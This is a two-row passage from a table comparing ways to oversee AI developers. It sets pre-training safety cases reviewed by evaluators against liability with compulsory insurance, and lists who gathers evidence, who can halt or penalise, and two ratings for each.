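| Safety case before training continues | The developer's evidence, tested by evaluators | Whoever must accept the case can halt the run | High with a regulator, low with an internal reviewer | Low with a regulator, very high with an internal reviewer |
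| Liability and compulsory insurance | Insurers' inspections before an accident, court disclosure after it | Courts award damages; insurers can refuse cover | Fairly high, since insurers risk their own money | Low, except that the developer may hide accidents |
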